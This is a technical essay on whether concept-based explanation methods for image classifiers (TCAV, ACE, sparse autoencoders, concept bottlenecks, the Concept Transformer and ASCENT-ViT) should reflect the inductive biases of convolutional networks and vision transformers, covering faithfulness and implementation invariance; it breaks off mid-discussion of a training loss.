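# Should concept-based explanations respect the inductive biases of the network they explain?

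## Concept explanations, network architectures and inductive bias

Concept-based explanation methods describe what an image-recognition network does in terms that people already use. A concept is a property a person can recognise, such as a colour, a texture or a part of an object, and a concept-based explainer links these properties to something inside the network. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) applied an explainer to a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. It found that the tyres and the police logo mattered a good deal for the class "police van", while the asphalt under the van did not.

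Designers of concept-based explanation methods usually want them to be model-agnostic, meaning that they work unchanged on any network. Suppose someone trains a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the same photographs and attaches the same concept explainer to each. The convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, while the transformer cuts the picture into squares and lets every square exchange information with every other. The explainer will produce a list of concepts for each network, and both lists may be plausible, meaning that they agree with what people expect or have annotated, whether or not the networks work that way. Faithfulness, how far an explanation represents what the network computes, is harder to achieve, and one unchanged method may not be equally faithful to two such different designs. This doubt became a debate after Sinha, Xiong and Zhang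 (2025), in *ASCENT-ViT*, criticised plug-in concept modules for ignoring how the underlying network works.

### From activations to concepts

Each layer of a network takes in numbers from the layer before and outputs new ones, called its activations. In a convolutional network, the activations for an image form a coarse grid laid over it, with the same number of channels at every position. In a vision transformer, they form a list of vectors called patch tokens, one for each square of the image. Concatenating these numbers in either network represents the image as a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Most concept-based explainers look for meaningful directions in such a space.

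The simplest way to find a direction is to supply examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They ran both sets through a trained network, recorded the activations at one layer, and trained a linear classifier on these activations to tell the two sets apart. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector, or concept activation vector (CAV). Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments.

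A direction for "striped" may exist in a layer without having any influence on the output, so Kim and colleagues added a test, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, h for the function by which the rest of the network turns those activations into a score for "zebra", and v for the concept vector. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative

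S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

and it is positive when a tiny step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. Since any random set of pictures also yields some vector, the procedure repeats the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score counts signs and ignores sizes. A concept that nudges every zebra image very slightly gets the same perfect score as one that settles the matter.

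TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Unsupervised methods try to discover them. Ghorbani and colleagues cut images of one class into segments, pass each segment through the network and cluster the resulting activations, so that a cluster of wheel segments becomes the concept "wheel". Their method, ACE, then ranks the clusters by TCAV score. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that clustering of this kind is one case of a more general operation, the factorisation

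A ≈ ZD

Here A is a table of activations with one row per example, D is a dictionary whose rows are concept directions, and Z records how much of each direction every example contains. The methods differ in the constraints they put on Z and D. ACE limits each example to exactly one direction, ICE requires the directions to be perpendicular, and CRAFT forbids negative numbers in both Z and D.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the variant that has attracted the most attention. A small network, the encoder, computes each row of Z from the activations and may leave only a few values non-zero. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions, but each activation vector is represented as a sum of only a few of them. None of these methods names the concepts, so a person has to look at the images that use an entry most strongly and decide that it stands for, say, fur. A good factorisation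 also doesn't show which concepts affect the output, so in *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel splits concept methods into an extraction phase, which produces the dictionary, and an importance phase, which estimates how much each entry contributes to a prediction.

A concept bottleneck model instead makes the network predict the label through concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the prediction into two functions, ŷ = f(g(x)), where g maps the image to a list of concept scores and f computes the label from those scores alone. The functions can be trained independently, with f learning from the true concept labels, or sequentially, with g trained first and f learning from its predictions. They can also be trained jointly, with a weight that trades accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the label. Because the label depends on the image only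 through the scores, a user can correct a wrong score by hand ("there is no bone spur in this x-ray") and see how the diagnosis changes.

The loss in accuracy was modest. On a set of 11,788 photographs covering 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as concepts, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the ordinary network. The extra labelling is a larger drawback, since somebody has to annotate the training images with concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a further problem called leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information about the label and the second stage relies on that information instead of the concepts. The prediction still passes through the concept scores, but their names no longer accurately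 describe what they contain.

### Explaining a trained network, or training one to explain

TCAV, ACE and SAEs are post-hoc methods, which means they are applied to a trained network without changing it. Kim and colleagues made this an explicit aim, "plug-in readiness", so that users with a working model would not have to retrain it. Concept bottlenecks and concept heads shape the network during training. A concept head is a module that predicts concepts from a network's features and uses those concepts to produce the output.

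A post-hoc method can fail because the network never learned the concept. Koh and colleagues tried to predict bird attributes from an ordinary network using linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to the network's activations. The average error was 0.093, compared with 0.031 to 0.034 for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network may have lacked some of the attributes, or it may have represented them in a form that a linear classifier cannot find. A bottleneck model avoids this problem because it is trained to predict the concepts, but those concepts explain only that model, not another network that a hospital already uses.

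*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) covers several methods that turn an already trained network into a concept bottleneck, including one that uses only a small set of images with concept labels. These methods are convenient, but they produce a new network. If the new network reaches its answers differently from the original, a faithful explanation of it doesn't faithfully explain the original.

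### What convolution guarantees

An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions to others before it has seen the data. Every learner needs some inductive bias, because countless rules fit any finite set of images but give different predictions for new ones. An inductive bias that comes from the network's design is called an architectural bias. The standard example is the convolutional network. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) describes its design as adding a prior that objects can appear anywhere in an image.

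A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over the image and records how well the filter matches at each place. The filter is local, since it covers only a few pixels at a time, and the layer uses the same weights everywhere. In one dimension, for a picture x and a filter w with weights at positions −k to k, the output at position t is

y(t) = Σ w(j) · x(t − j)

with the sum running over j. Now move the picture by s pixels, so that the new picture is x(t − s). The new output is Σ w(j) · x(t − s − j), which is y(t − s), the old output moved by s pixels. This property is translation equivariance: the output changes in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. If the network then averages over all positions, or takes the maximum, the location drops out and the result is translation invariance, an output that stays the same. A detector that has learned a wheel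 in one corner therefore works in every other corner without further examples.

The derivation assumes a picture without edges. Real layers usually pad the border with zeros, and Kayhan and van Gemert found that networks can use this padding to detect position. They built a network with one convolutional layer, a single 5×5 filter and a global maximum at the end. Its output should not depend on position, yet it learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether an identical patch lay at the top left or the bottom right. A filter can learn a response that falls outside the image, and so disappears, when an object is near one edge. In deep networks the effect reaches far inwards. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network of moderate size, could still classify the location with a 128-pixel border around the picture, whereas every pixel of a standard 224-pixel image lies within 112 pixels of an edge.

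Strides and pooling are a second exception. Convolutional networks shrink their grids, for instance by keeping only the larger of each pair of neighbouring values. In an example from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019), the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 pools to 0, 1, 0, 1, but the same signal shifted by one place pools to 1, 1, 1, 1. After one halving of the grid, equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of two places. Each further halving doubles that minimum shift, so after three halvings equivariance holds only for multiples of eight pixels. Blurring before each reduction reduces the problem. In ResNet-50, it made classifications up to 2.1 percentage points more consistent under shifts, and accuracy also rose.

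A convolutional feature map is guaranteed to shift exactly with the image only away from the borders and only when the shift is a multiple of the network's total stride.

Convolution alone does not make a network scale-invariant, although many papers also credit convolutional networks with this property. A filter that matches a wheel ten pixels wide does not match the same wheel at twenty. *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks* (Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders, 2019) states that convolutional networks have no built-in mechanism for transformations other than translation, and constructs a special convolution to handle scale. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) makes the same point formally, showing that the equivariance equation holds only when the scaling factor is 1. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless list scale invariance among the explicit inductive biases of convolutional networks. So does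 *ViTAEv2* (2022), but it attributes the invariance to the fusion of features from several resolutions. Such fusion is an additional design choice. It gives a network features it can use to recognise both large and small wheels, but does not guarantee that its outputs for the two will agree.

### Vision transformers and Swin

The vision transformer (ViT) is based on the design of language models. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches yields 196. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence. The network computes its final prediction from an extra token, the class token, which does not represent a patch.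 The layers alternate between self-attention and a small network that processes each token separately. Self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all tokens, where the weights depend on how well the tokens match.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues state that the Vision Transformer has little inductive bias specific to images. Before training, its position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, and the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out that some locality remains. Cutting the image into patches already groups nearby pixels, and when engineers adapt a model to a new image size, they interpolate between the embeddings of neighbouring positions.

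A standard ViT guarantees neither equivariance nor invariance under translation, although most of its parts are shift-equivariant. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists global self-attention, normalisation and the per-token networks as shift-equivariant. The exceptions are in the first steps. The patch embedding samples the image in steps of a whole patch, and the absolute position embeddings add the same vector at a given position whatever content has moved there. A standard ViT also lacks these guarantees for rotation and reflection, so *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) redesigns the patch embedding and the attention to build these symmetries in.

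*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin et al., 2021) lies between the two designs. It starts from patches of 4×4 pixels and restricts attention to windows of 7×7 patches. Fixed windows would never exchange information, so every other block shifts them by about half their width, and patches separated by a boundary in one block share a window in the next. Between stages, the network merges each group of 2×2 neighbouring patches into one. For a 224-pixel image, the grid shrinks from 56×56 to 7×7, the same resolution as in a typical convolutional network, and a single window then covers the whole image. Instead of absolute position embeddings, Swin adds to the attention weights a learned term that depends only on the offset between two patches.

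Liu and colleagues write that this bias "encourages certain translation invariance". In the small version of Swin, relative positions gave 81.3% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, against 80.5% for absolute positions, and the gain was larger for labelling every pixel of a scene. However, the bias does not guarantee invariance. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) notes that any shift other than a multiple of the window size changes which tokens share a window, and therefore what the attention computes.

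These designs also affect which part of the image an activation reflects. In the early layers of a convolutional network, the activations at a grid position depend only on the pixels around it. In a ViT, a patch token can hold information from anywhere in the image after the first attention layer. An explainer that highlights a square because its token contains "beak" relies on the token reflecting the content of that square, which the ViT's design does not enforce. This difference between the architectures shrinks with depth, since late convolutional layers also draw on very large regions.

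### Regularities from training, and assumptions of the explainer

A network's architecture limits the functions it can compute, and training selects one of them. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViTs on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularisation, the models scored a few points below convolutional networks of comparable size. With 14 to 300 million images, the ViTs matched or overtook the convolutional networks. It seems that data can substitute for an architectural bias. This leaves open whether the trained transformer learns the same regularities that convolution would have given it.

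Image models can often learn translation equivariance without an architecture designed for it. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of trained image models. It measured how fast a model's output changes as the image begins to shift, a rate that is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. Larger and more accurate models came closer to zero regardless of architecture, and vision transformers were often more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks. The main cause of the remaining error in both families was aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse detail because a layer samples too sparsely. Both pooling and the simple non-linear functions in all these networks cause aliasing.

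One limit of this evidence is that the derivative concerns very small shifts, and Gruver and colleagues call it a proxy for equivariance under large ones. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) also object, in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, that the measure assumes how hidden features should change when the image does. It failed to detect any equivariance in networks built to be exactly rotation-equivariant, because their channels mix as the image rotates. This objection weakens the layer-by-layer results more than the comparison of final class scores, which should stay the same when an image shifts. Using a measure without that assumption, Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on transformed copies of images usually increases equivariance but does not ensure it. A learned regularity that holds on familiar images may not hold on unfamiliar ones.

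The transformer architecture does not guarantee translation equivariance, but a trained transformer may be nearly translation equivariant. An architecture-aware explainer, one whose design uses facts about the network's architecture, could therefore misdescribe the trained network as badly as an explainer that ignores the architecture.

Explanation methods also make assumptions. TCAV assumes that a linear boundary can separate a concept from everything else. It also flattens a convolutional layer's activations into one long vector, with a separate coordinate for each channel at each position. Stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right therefore fall on different coordinates, and the classifier has to learn from a few dozen pictures that they are the same concept. The network did not have to learn this because it applies the same filters at every position. On a ViT, the user must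 choose between flattening all the tokens, averaging them, and using the class token alone, and each choice is a guess about where the concept is represented. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which are both convolutional, so their results do not show which guess is right.

ACE requires more of the network because it enlarges every segment to the full input size and ignores its proportions, so that a small wheel fills the frame. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best with classifiers that are robust to changes in scale and aspect ratio, and convolution does not provide that robustness. The method worked well enough on Inception V3, where removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. On another network, the same resizing might split one concept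 across several clusters.

Many SAE dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and Rocchi and colleagues report that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can produce very different ones. So if an SAE yields "wheel" for the convolutional network but only "round dark thing" for the transformer, the difference may come from the architecture, what each network learned, or the SAE's settings.

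## Four meanings of "respecting" a bias, and the argument for it

Sinha and colleagues argue against plug-in concept modules by analogy with vision transformers. Engineers improved these transformers by giving them some of the biases of convolutional networks, so, the argument goes, designers of concept modules should choose biases with the same care. ASCENT-ViT therefore uses a small convolutional network inside the module to compute features at several scales, and combines them with the transformer's patch tokens.

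The complaint is that explainers ignore how a network works, but the remedy gives the explainer an ability that the network lacks. The analogy is also about performance, and a bias's benefit to a classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it makes an explanation more faithful. "Respecting a bias" covers at least four demands here, and a method can meet one while failing another.

### Four demands

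ASCENT-ViT respects a bias in the sense of supplying one that the network lacks. A standard vision transformer has no built-in way to represent a small wheel and a large one as the same concept, so ASCENT-ViT adds a module with multi-scale features. Part of the evidence for each concept then comes from convolutional layers outside the transformer, so the module does not follow the original transformer's computation.

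Another demand is that an explainer should keep the network's symmetries. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, consider networks whose output stays the same under a group of transformations, such as shifts. If the network gives the same answer for the shifted picture, they argue, a faithful list of concepts should stay the same too. They also give a recipe that makes any explainer e invariant:

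e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(g·x)

Here G is the group of transformations, |G| is the number of transformations in it, and the sum averages the explanations of all transformed copies of the image. This averaging makes any explainer invariant, however bad it is. An explainer that returns "fur" for every image, regardless of the network, is perfectly invariant even without averaging, but it gives no information about what the network computes.

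An explainer may also have to match how the network stores concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using a sparse autoencoder commits a researcher to the theory that the network represents concepts as directions and activates only a few of them at a time. Even if the theory is right about "striped" in some layer, later layers may not use that direction. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts it, the presence of information does not imply its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a pattern of activations a representation only if the information is present and the network uses it. They also require that copying the pattern into the activations for an image without stripes can make the network treat the image as striped.

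The strictest demand is that an explanation should follow the network's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. An explanation of this kind must not add a bias that the network lacks. If a transformer recognises a wheel twenty pixels wide but misses the same wheel at ten, a correct account of its computation includes "wheel" only for the first image. A scale-aware head that finds both wheels would describe that transformer less accurately, even though it detects wheels better.

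### The argument

Sinha and colleagues do not derive their proposal from faithfulness, but such an argument is easy to construct:

1. An explanation should represent the network's internal computation.
2. The network's architecture shapes that computation.
3. An explainer whose assumptions don't fit the computation will misreport it.
4. Explainers should therefore be architecture-aware.

This argument favours explainers that keep the network's symmetries, match how it stores concepts or follow its computation. It does not support a head that adds a bias from elsewhere. Such a head needs a separate defence, for instance that the new model is more accurate or easier for people to correct.

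### Implementation invariance

A well-known principle from work on attribution conflicts with the idea that explanations should represent internal computation. Attribution methods divide the credit for an output among the input features, such as the pixels of an image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Its axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical results for any two such networks.

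They offer two reasons. First, attribution means assigning blame or credit for the output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't refer to the implementation. Second, a network with more parameters than it needs can learn the same function with different weights, depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. Few users would want the explanation to vary with those numbers.

Gradients satisfy the axiom automatically. If f depends on g through an intermediate quantity h, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂g, so computing the gradient through h gives the same result as computing it directly. Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, instead use ratios of finite differences,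 which do not generally obey the chain rule.

Their counterexample consists of two tiny networks. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output. When x₁ is below 1, both output 0, and otherwise their inner expressions are equal. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT assigns the same values for f, but 2 and −1 for g.

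DeepLIFT's two answers differ because f and g subtract 1 at different points. In f, the subtraction happens after the inputs are combined. The sum rises by 2 but the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves each input's contribution. In g, the subtraction happens in a unit that only x₁ feeds, so it reduces only x₁'s contribution, from 3 to 2. Sundararajan and colleagues regard such details as unimportant. But for somebody who wants to know how the network reached its output, the location of the threshold is part of the explanation.

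*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) motivates the axiom by warning that, without it, attributions may carry information about the architecture. The designer of an architecture-aware explainer wants that information. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adopts the axiom but grants that one could also consider methods that depend on the implementation. The axiom therefore seems to be more a choice about what to explain than a general truth about explanation.

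Some tests of faithfulness use a related idea. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed how researchers test explanations of language models and found that many assume, without saying so, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption but do not defend it.

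### One function, different hidden units

A simpler case shows what is wrong with the assumption. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right halves of an image, and let two networks compute y = x₁ + x₂. Network A has hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and outputs the first. Network B has hidden units x₁ and x₂, and outputs their sum.

If an image has brightness 3 on the left and 1 on the right, both networks output 4. Integrated gradients, starting from a black image, credits the left half with 3 and the right half with 1 for both networks. This fully answers how much each half contributed to the score, and it would be odd to want different answers for A and B.

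Now suppose an engineer sets single hidden units to zero:

| | Hidden values | Output without the first unit | Output without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 4 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Network B | 3 and 1 | 1 | 3 |

Network A has a unit for overall brightness, which fully determines the output, and a unit for the contrast between left and right, which does not affect the output. Network B has no unit for either. If an explanation is meant to identify the concepts a network computes to produce its output, it should give "overall brightness" for A and "left brightness and right brightness" for B. An explainer that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about at least one.

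Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, gives a general way to measure such differences. His main example is addition modulo p, the arithmetic of a clock with p hours. One system is a table with a separate answer for each pair of numbers, and another applies a single rule to all pairs. Both give the right answers with the same confidence, but changing one table entry leaves the others intact, whereas any change to the rule affects every pair. Lžičař counts the independent ways the predictions can change. There are p²(p − 1) for the table and p − 1 for the rule, or 100 and 4 when p = 5.

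Weight sharing in a convolutional network works like the single rule. Changing a filter changes the response at every position in the image at once. A network with a separate copy of the filter at each position could compute the same function, but someone could change its response in the top left corner alone. No one can tell from the outputs which of the two networks produced them. Lžičař stresses that his count applies to a family of changes the researcher specifies beforehand, and is not a way to discover the mechanism from the predictions.

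An explanation that looks inside a network can still misdescribe its mechanism. For example, a network C could have hidden units x₁ + x₂ and x₂, with an output that again copies the first. TCAV gives B and C different scores for the concept "brighter on the left". In B, the boundary between images with and without the concept runs where the two hidden units are equal, so the concept vector points along (1, −1). The gradient of the output is (1, 1), so the sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is 0. In C, the boundary runs where the first unit is twice the second, so the concept vector points along (1, −2). The gradient is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is positive for every image and the TCAV score is 1.

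Networks B and C compute the same function, and neither network's output depends on which side is brighter. In C, a step along (1, −2) also raises overall brightness, and TCAV attributes this side effect to the concept. The explanation changes with the implementation but still describes it incorrectly. TCAV's result depends on the angles between directions in the hidden space, which differ between B and C. The angles are the same in A and B because A's hidden space is a flipped and evenly stretched copy of B's, so the signs for A and B agree for every concept with a straight boundary.

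That also raises the question of whether A and B have different mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the view that a system implements a computation when the computation mirrors the system's causal structure, after a suitable translation of the system's variables. The answer then depends on which translations are allowed. A linear change of coordinates turns A into B, so they share a mechanism if any such change is allowed, but not if each variable must be a single unit. Concept vectors are directions that may run across many units, so users of concept explainers already accept some translation, though they seldom say how much.

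### Explaining the function or the mechanism

Implementation invariance and explanatory faithfulness conflict only if they are meant to answer the same question. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) sorts the questions that people ask about AI systems, using a scheme that David Marr devised for the study of vision. Its example is a system that assesses loan risk. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and the answer lies in facts about the world that the system's variables represent, such as income or date of birth. An engineer who has to change the system's behaviour asks how it works, and has to look at the internal states between input and output.

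Networks A and B are the same to the applicant. They are very different to an engineer who wants to make them smaller, because removing A's second unit does no harm but removing B's ruins the sum. The premise that an explanation should represent the internal computation therefore holds for explanations given to the engineer, but not for many given to the applicant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that the best explanation depends on its purpose, and that somebody who wants guarantees about a model needs more detail than somebody who wants to steer it roughly.

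Concept-based explanations fall between the two. "Do stripes raise the zebra score?" sounds like a question about the function, and a user could try to answer it by adding stripes to pictures. Kim and colleagues compute the answer in a hidden layer, so it depends on how the network arranges that layer. It would help if papers on concept methods stated which question they mean to answer.

### A concept measure that uses only outputs

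Someone who asks only about a model's answers can ignore its hidden layers. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) developed a measure that does this in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. Let h(x) be the model's answer for image x, +1 for "zebra" and −1 for "not zebra". Let c(x), between −1 and +1, record how far a concept is present in the image. A person or a captioning program supplies this value, independently of the model. Let p(x) be the probability of encountering image x. Three axioms narrow down the form of M, a number that expresses the concept's influence on the model's answers.

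Linearity requires every image to contribute separately, so that the effect of stripes in one picture does not depend on the other pictures:

M = Σ m(h(x), c(x), p(x))

Recursivity concerns the probabilities. Suppose someone replaces an image with two images that have the same h and c and that share its probability between them. Then M must stay the same. So m for a probability p₁ + p₂ equals m for p₁ plus m for p₂, and at least for rational probabilities this means that each image counts in proportion to its probability:

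M = Σ p(x) · s(h(x), c(x))

Similarity requires s to be high when h(x) and c(x) are close and low when they are far apart. Many functions do this, so the axioms do not single out one formula. Feng and colleagues choose the product, which gives

M = E[h(x) · c(x)]

where E is the average over images. To estimate M, one multiplies answer and concept for each image in a sample and takes the mean. There are two one-sided versions. E[c(x) | h(x) = 1] averages the concept over the images that the model calls zebras, and Feng and colleagues read it as the necessity of the concept. E[h(x) | c(x) ≥ θ] averages the answers over images in which the concept reaches a threshold θ, and they read it as sufficiency.

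Suppose a model labels 20 of 100 photographs as zebras, and stripes appear in 18 of those 20 and in 10 of the other 80. The label and the concept agree on 88 photographs and disagree on 12, so M = 0.76. The measure of necessity is (18 − 2)/20 = 0.8, and the measure of sufficiency is (18 − 10)/28, or about 0.29. The model rarely labels a photograph without stripes as a zebra, but it often gives photographs with stripes another label.

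The measure makes it possible to compare models that share no internal parts. Feng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on photographs of 20 kinds of object with 64 labelled concepts. Both reached 87% accuracy. For the class "cat", "tail", "torso" and "leg" had higher values in the forest, while "eye" had a higher value in the regression. For "chair", the forest was more sensitive to "leather" than the regression was, which did not match the data. They also compared two training algorithms on the same convolutional network. AdamW gave slightly higher accuracy than SGD (60.3% against 58.5%), but the AdamW model's "motorbike" predictions coincided too often with "leg" and too rarely with "engine".

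Feng and colleagues also used the measure to improve CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. Ten of these descriptions matched images containing irrelevant concepts, such as "head" and "ear" for "bottle". The researchers subtracted a tenth of each irrelevant concept's text vector from the class's vector, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.680 to 0.704.

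The measure is weak because it depends only on how answers and concepts occur together in a given collection of images. Suppose a network recognises zebras by the dry grass around them. Almost every picture of a zebra contains stripes, so stripes will get a high value for necessity, although the network would give the same answer if someone painted them out. The high value is therefore wrong about the network's function, regardless of its mechanism. Adding images of striped animals on other backgrounds would expose the error, but the user has to think of including them.

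Feng and colleagues also prove a link to TCAV, which they take to measure necessity. The proof applies to the last layer of a model and to a version of TCAV that averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. To keep the difference between the two measures below 0.1, the theorem requires every image in the class to have a cosine similarity above 0.998 with the class's weight vector, where 1 means the same direction. Few real classifiers are likely to come near this.

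### The practical case for generic tools

Even people who care about mechanisms have reasons to want model-agnostic tools. The comparison between a regression and a forest needed a method that worked on both, and a forest has no layers for an architecture-aware explainer to examine. If two networks are explained by explainers with different designs, we can't tell whether a difference between the explanations comes from the networks or the explainers. Using the same explainer for both only partly solves this problem if it reads internal activations, because its assumptions may suit one network better than the other.

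Another reason to use a generic explainer is that it can be reused. Sinha and colleagues tried their module on seven vision-transformer architectures. Someone who built a separate explainer for each would have to test all seven for faithfulness, then build and test another for each new architecture. A generic explainer with known faults may be safer than a tailored one that nobody has tested.

Access is probably the strongest reason. TCAV needs hidden activations and gradients, and the owner of a commercial model may release neither. Feng and colleagues cite this as a motive for their work. An outside auditor who can only submit images and read the answers cannot use an architecture-aware explainer, and a measure of how the answers correlate with "skin tone" or "hospital logo" is much better than nothing. But outputs alone aren't enough for every use. Repairing CLIP, for example, required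 its text vectors.

### From the architecture to the computation

The rest of the argument matters to an engineer who wants the mechanism and has access. Architecture shapes computation, but training can also produce regularities that the architecture doesn't guarantee, such as the learned equivariance of vision transformers. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined convolutional networks that flatten their last feature map. Flattening gives each position its own weights, so the design no longer guarantees translation invariance. When the researchers trained such a network on randomly shifted images, it still became almost invariant.

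Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, designed an experiment to separate architecture from algorithm. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. They then compared the networks' internal representations, using a score that is near 1 when two groups of networks cannot be told apart by their representations alone. Networks with the same algorithm scored high despite their different architectures. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

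Sun and Toneva put the algorithms in by hand, so these networks show what is possible, not what training tends to produce. But they found a similar pattern in two families of trained transformer language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, but only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had traced the components responsible and found that the two families solve the task differently. We can therefore infer rather little about how a model does this task from the fact that it is a transformer.

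The remaining premise, that an explainer with mismatched assumptions will misreport the computation, is not always true. TCAV ignores the fact that networks A and B have different hidden units, which does no harm there, but ignoring hidden units produces a clear error for C. It takes experiments on symmetries and on concept dictionaries to determine how much harm a mismatch does in real networks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation and loses something, so researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

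With these corrections, the premises support a weaker conclusion than the one Sinha and colleagues want. The weaker conclusion is that an explainer of the mechanism should make assumptions that are true of the trained network. The architecture guarantees some of these in advance, as with shared filters, and it would be wasteful to ignore those guarantees. Whether the other assumptions hold needs to be measured in the trained network.

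## Concept heads that add a bias the network lacks

ASCENT-ViT extends the Concept Transformer, a concept head that can replace the last layer of any image classifier, whatever its architecture. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022) introduced this head in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*. Sinha and colleagues kept it almost unchanged, fed it convolutional features as well as patch tokens, and used the original as their main baseline. Comparing the two heads on the same backbone (the network beneath the head) is therefore the obvious way to find out what the added bias achieves.

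### The generic head

The Concept Transformer has a learned vector for each concept, such as "red wing". For each patch p and concept c, it computes an attention weight α(p, c), which is larger the better the patch token matches the concept's vector. The weights of one patch sum to 1 over all the concepts. Averaging over the P patches gives the relevance of a concept to the image:

γ(c) = (1/P) Σ α(p, c)

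The score for class i is then a weighted sum over the concepts,

score(i) = Σ β(c, i) · γ(c)

where β(c, i) is a learned weight that is the same for every image. If "red wing" has a relevance of 0.3 and a weight of 5 for "cardinal", it adds 1.5 to the cardinal score. The explanation is the list of these contributions. For bird photographs, Rigotti and colleagues use two such heads and average their scores. One reads the patch tokens and handles concepts with a location, such as wing colour. The other reads the class token and handles concepts that belong to the whole bird, such as its general shape.

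They describe the explanations as faithful by design and plausible by construction. They base the claim of faithfulness on a short proof. Suppose "red wing" has its largest weight for the class "cardinal". Setting the relevance of "red wing" to zero then lowers the cardinal score relative to every other class's score, so the probability of "cardinal" must fall.

The proof is correct, but it covers only the step from relevances to class scores. Most of the computation happens earlier, in the layers that turn pixels into patch tokens. The result also holds regardless of what each concept's vector represents, so it would still be true if someone shuffled the concept names after training, even though nearly every explanation would then be wrong.

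The names get their meaning from the training loss:

L = L_class + λ‖A − H‖²

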